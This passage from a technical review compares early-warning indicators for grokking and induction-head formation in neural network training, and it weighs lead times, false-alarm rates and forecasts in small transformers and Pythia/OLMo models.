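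### A lead-time law that a clock also satisfies

Xu fits the 11 SCAN leads with a power law in the grokking time:

$$\Delta t=0.149\;t_{\text{grok}}^{\,1.18},\qquad R^2=0.990.$$

He takes the exponent above 1 to mean that the alarm comes proportionally earlier when training is slow. But lead time is event time minus alarm time, so an alarm that always comes early gives a good fit by construction. The alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000, so in the slow runs the lead time nearly equals the event time.

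The same law fits nearly as well if the alarm is set to go off at step 1,000 in each of the 11 runs, regardless of what the network is doing. The resulting lead times give an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985. The same objection applies to the fits for the bracket task and modular arithmetic, which have exponents of 1.13 and 1.27.

The law also fails for runs longer than about 39,000 steps, where it predicts a lead longer than the run itself, which would put the alarm before the start of training. For the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000, it predicts a lead of about 140,000 steps.

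A better test is whether later alarms go with later events at the same learning rate. The SCAN runs have only three seeds per rate, too few to settle this, but they show little sign of such a relationship. At a learning rate of 0.0005, two networks triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

### Class separation inside the network

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks for a change in how a network represents examples it has not trained on. The experimenter records the activations just before the output layer and groups them by correct answer. ILDR, the inter/intra-class distance ratio, is

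$$\text{ILDR}=\frac{\text{mean squared distance between class centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own centre}}.$$

The ratio rises as examples with the same answer draw together and examples with different answers move apart. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold on one seed and then kept it fixed.

The main test used multiplication modulo 97 with eight seeds. The alarm preceded grokking in every run, by 500 to 1,300 steps (mean 950). The test included no runs without grokking, so this indicator has no measured false-alarm rate either.

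An alarm fixed at step 4,000 would also have preceded all eight events, with a slightly longer mean lead of 1,100 steps. But ILDR helps to tell the runs apart, which a fixed alarm cannot do. The rank correlation between its alarm times and the grokking times is about 0.89. That is promising for runs with identical settings, although the experiment did not compare ILDR with the loss on the same held-out examples, which is the obvious alternative.

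How far the alarm precedes grokking depends heavily on the amount of training data. In single runs, the alarm came 3,400 steps before grokking when the network trained on 20 percent of all pairs, and 500 steps before at 30 percent. At 40 percent, it came 500 steps after grokking, and at 50 percent it came at the same step. Golwala suggests that with more data, the network learns to use its new representation almost as soon as it forms. The alarm also does not show how close the network is to success. In a separate test with five seeds, accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7 to 99 percent.

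Golwala's weight-norm alarm came after grokking in all eight runs, by 450 steps on average. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports a more favourable result for addition modulo 37, where the norm gave a slightly earlier signal than the paper's own measure of how training examples cluster. The two results may be compatible, because Golwala's rule waits until the norm has fallen by a quarter, whereas the other paper refers to its continuing decline. A measured lead therefore depends on the alarm rule as much as on the quantity being tracked.

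### An indicator with measured false alarms

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang and colleagues report both lead times and false alarms. They record the log-probability that a transformer gives to the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples and summarise these values with 19 quantiles. They then fit a linear model to how the quantiles change over a short window of training. The indicator is the residual, the part of the record the linear model does not reproduce.

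The test set had five modular-addition runs that grokked and 12 that did not. The alarm compares the residual with a baseline from the same run, and the choice of threshold makes a large difference:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected, of 5 | False alarms, of 12 | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 | 11 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 | 6 | 1,068 |
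| 20 times baseline, once | 2 | 3 | not reported |

Wang and colleagues fixed the middle rule in advance. It gave false alarms on half of the negative runs, and it had so few successes that the 95 percent confidence interval for its median lead is wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, it gave no false alarms but detected none of the grokking runs.

The residual does better at ranking runs. A randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen negative run about 93 percent of the time. This separation is little evidence of whether an alarm set in advance would come in time.

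*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* also includes runs that did not grok. On modular addition, its measure distinguished these from the grokking runs 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. However, the experimenters had to align the runs by grokking epoch to see the measure cross its critical value, and someone monitoring a run does not know that epoch in advance.

The evidence for some published lead times is even weaker. *Feature Lottery?* acknowledges that its lead times depend on thresholds chosen after the event and on one seed per condition. In one case, the experimenters changed the training to disturb the network, but the early change in the indicator preceded an improvement.

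### In-context regression: stages identified afterwards

Research on in-context regression has divided training into stages without trying to predict them. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the local learning coefficient, an effective count of parameters, in a small language model and in regression transformers. An automated procedure places stage boundaries where the coefficient levels off.

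Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the coefficient coincide with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour, and call this suggestive evidence of a link. But a change that coincides with an event gives no warning of it, and a plateau is hard to recognise until the curve has been flat for some time. They set no alarm threshold and measured no lead times, so their results cannot be compared with those on grokking.

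Carroll and colleagues also identify the turning point in hindsight, because they define it as the step with the lowest error on new tasks, which an observer can confirm only after the error has risen again. Their other method combines the predictions of all the networks throughout training and finds the directions in which they vary most. When the training runs are plotted along these directions, temporary generalization appears as a bend towards ridge regression. The plot uses the complete runs, so it does not show whether an observer could recognise the bend in time.

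### Forecasting induction from its precursor

Howe's study is the most thorough test of a warning indicator so far. It tracks a component that forms before induction in a small language model and uses it to predict when the model will acquire induction.

A two-layer transformer performs induction in two stages. In the sequence $A\,B\ldots A$, a first-layer attention head records at $B$ that the previous token was $A$. At the second $A$, a second-layer head attends to the position with this record and copies $B$. The precursor is the first-layer head's attention to the previous token.

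In Howe's 30 runs that differed only in seed, the networks trained on an artificial language with repeated passages. The alarm goes off when the previous-token score reaches 0.10. The event occurs when the network's advantage in predicting repeated text is at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a 2-nat advantage means about 7.4 times the probability.

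The alarm came before the event in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 percent of the time to the event. Alarm times had a rank correlation of 0.977 with event times. A rule based on training loss had the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe chose the best threshold for it with hindsight, so it was essentially detecting the event as it happened. The preregistered comparison used only rank correlation, which is equal for the two rules, so Howe now recommends reporting correlation and lead together.

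Early improvement in copying did not predict the timing of the transition (rank correlation −0.03). In this language, the internal component contained information about individual runs that the network's behaviour did not.

Howe then used the alarm to forecast the event. From 15 of the runs, he set an interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the event fell within it in all 15 remaining runs. The interval is 300 steps wide, while event times across the 30 seeds vary by 1,750 steps. An experimenter can therefore predict the event much more precisely with the alarm than from earlier runs at the same settings alone.

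### Three blind tests

For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule before training new networks. The first test used wider networks and less repetition, and the interval contained the event in all 10 runs. The second used a new artificial language, and the interval contained the event in 9 of 10 runs. Neither test had a false alarm, though each included only three runs without the event.

A separate experiment showed that these successes depended on which changes were tested. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In both cases, a forecast that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm would have been wrong.

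Howe found a more stable pattern in the ratio of alarm time to event time. Across 80 runs, the ratio had a median of 0.843 and ranged from 0.739 to 0.898, even though the event times varied threefold. An alarm that always fired at the same time would not produce this pattern, because its ratio would also vary threefold. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the commutator defect than the power law is.

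The third blind test used the ratio at a new learning rate. The prediction was that the event would come between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it did in all 5 runs. However, this interval is much wider than the one under the earlier rule. For an alarm at step 5,000, it runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, which is 1,250 steps compared with 300. At the 95 percent confidence level, five successes in five runs are also compatible with a true coverage as low as 55 percent, compared with 74 percent for the ten successes in the first test.

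### The trap language and its repair

None of the 15 negative runs in the first language triggered the alarm. Contrary to Howe's expectation, the precursor did not form in the ten runs on text without repetition, because in such a simple language attention to the previous token helps only when passages repeat.

In the trap language, the precursor is useful to networks for something besides induction. It took three attempts to make a suitable version. The first was too hard to learn, so forming the precursor brought no benefit. The second had so much else to learn that induction did not appear within the training budget. In the third, the false alarms on the ten blocked runs came between steps 650 and 4,400.

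For this case, Howe had specified in advance a combined rule that requires both previous-token attention and an early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The rule did not trigger in any of the ten runs that were blocked from learning induction. In ten runs that could learn induction, it triggered in the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The repair works, but it may depend on different information in the two languages. In the trap language, previous-token attention forms early for other reasons, so when the combined alarm fires probably depends mainly on the improvement in copying. In the first language, that improvement contained no information about timing. Howe does not explain the difference, and a third kind of language might again change which half of the rule matters.

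The scores so far compare as follows. They are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and each author chose a different success criterion.

| Indicator | Task | Runs with the event | Negative runs checked for alarms | Lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | SCAN | 12 | none reported | 44–97% of event time in 11 runs | unknown |
| ILDR | Modular multiplication | 8 | none | 9–24% of event time | unknown |
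| Residual | Modular addition | 5 | 12 | median 1,068 steps | 6 |
| Previous-token attention | Induction, first language | 30 | 15 | median 975 steps | 0 |
| Previous-token attention | Induction, trap language | not scored separately | 10 | not reported | 10 |
| Combined rule | Induction, trap language | 10 | 10 | median 1,900 steps | 0 |

Howe published his predictions and rules in his own online repository before running the tests. This gives some protection against choosing them afterwards, but less than registration with an independent body would. The figures from this single-author work are provisional until another group repeats it, which would take few resources.

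### Probes that failed on grokking

Howe also reports what went wrong in 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In some runs, interventions changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of 100.

On ordinary MNIST runs, a forecaster that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60 percent of the grokking delay. It failed when Howe set its thresholds on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions. The forecaster used the weight norm to avoid false alarms, and the interventions had changed how the norm related to grokking. The norm alone also failed, with a median lead of zero.

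A probe of the networks' internal representations still gave warning after the change, with leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it tended to give false alarms when negative runs resembled successful ones. Adding a condition on the norm, with limits taken from earlier research, helped reduce these false alarms, and the two conditions together gave a lead of 12,400 steps. As with the combined rule for induction, a rule based on an understanding of the mechanism worked better than thresholds fitted to one set of runs.

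On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept its false-alarm rate within 5 percent. Some blocked runs had developed more of the structure the probes measured than successful runs had before grokking.

A spectral probe that needed no labelled examples initially had a lead of 34,200 steps, far longer than any other indicator's. In a preregistered repeat, it gave false alarms on new negative runs. Howe concluded that the probe had mostly detected which intervention a run had received.

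### Evidence from larger language models

Previous-token attention also came before induction in all seven suites of published language models that Howe examined, five of Pythia and one each of OLMo and OLMo-2. After 1.07 billion tokens, the Pythia models had a previous-token score of 0.37, about ten times the baseline, but almost no advantage on repeated text. At the next checkpoint, that advantage was 9.7 nats. OLMo had a previous-token score of 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, when its copying score was still below the threshold, and its copying score passed the threshold by 12 billion.

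This agreement shows that the precursor is not limited to small networks or artificial languages. These models can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because all of them acquired induction, and their checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lead time precisely.

One Pythia model later lost much of its induction ability, with its score falling from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A forecast of when a capability will first appear therefore does not guarantee that the finished model will have it.

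Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts the timing from only the batch size and context length. They fitted it to 35 models, and adding the number of parameters did not significantly improve the fit. The formula held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. A developer could therefore measure the timing in a small model trained with the batch size and context length planned for a large one.

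The formula is less precise than its correlation of 0.98 suggests. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula predicts a transition at about 0.8 billion tokens, or 1.1 billion with the paper's rounded constant. Howe found induction absent at 1.07 billion tokens and present at 2.1 billion. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies define the transition.

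Aoyama and colleagues also thought that the transition had probably happened before OLMo's earliest saved copy, at 4 billion tokens, but Howe's measurements put the transition between 8 and 12 billion tokens. The formula and the precursor are best used together, because the formula gives a rough time for a planned run and the precursor corrects that estimate once the run is under way.

### Capabilities without a known precursor

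Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. This limits the method more seriously than the size of his networks does. Researchers know the precursor to induction because they had already analyzed the inner workings of networks that could do it. They cannot do the same for a capability that no model has yet shown. The method is therefore best suited to abilities that earlier models have acquired and a new model is expected to acquire too.

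Indicators that don't require knowing the mechanism would avoid the problem, but their record is poor. The residual gave false alarms in half of its negative runs, Howe's spectral probe failed when repeated, and the false-alarm rate of the commutator defect is unknown. The broad monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* usually gave no advance warning, and its timing ranged from 20 steps early to 10 steps late. These are only a few indicators, and a better one may exist.

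A component identified in a small model can be worth watching in a larger one. For example, the precursor of induction that researchers found in small networks also appeared before induction in Pythia and OLMo. This approach requires a small model that has the capability, so it can't be used for abilities that appear only at large scale. A large model may also learn an ability differently from a small one.

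Even a known precursor may be misleading. In natural text, as in Howe's trap language, the previous word helps to predict the next one, so previous-token attention would probably form whether or not a model could learn induction. The combined rule deals with this by also requiring an early improvement in copying. To apply the same idea to another capability, a developer therefore needs both a known precursor and a test that detects the capability's first signs. Howe suggests that developers also train blocked versions of their models to check for false alarms, but to block a capability they must know what training data or architecture it depends on.
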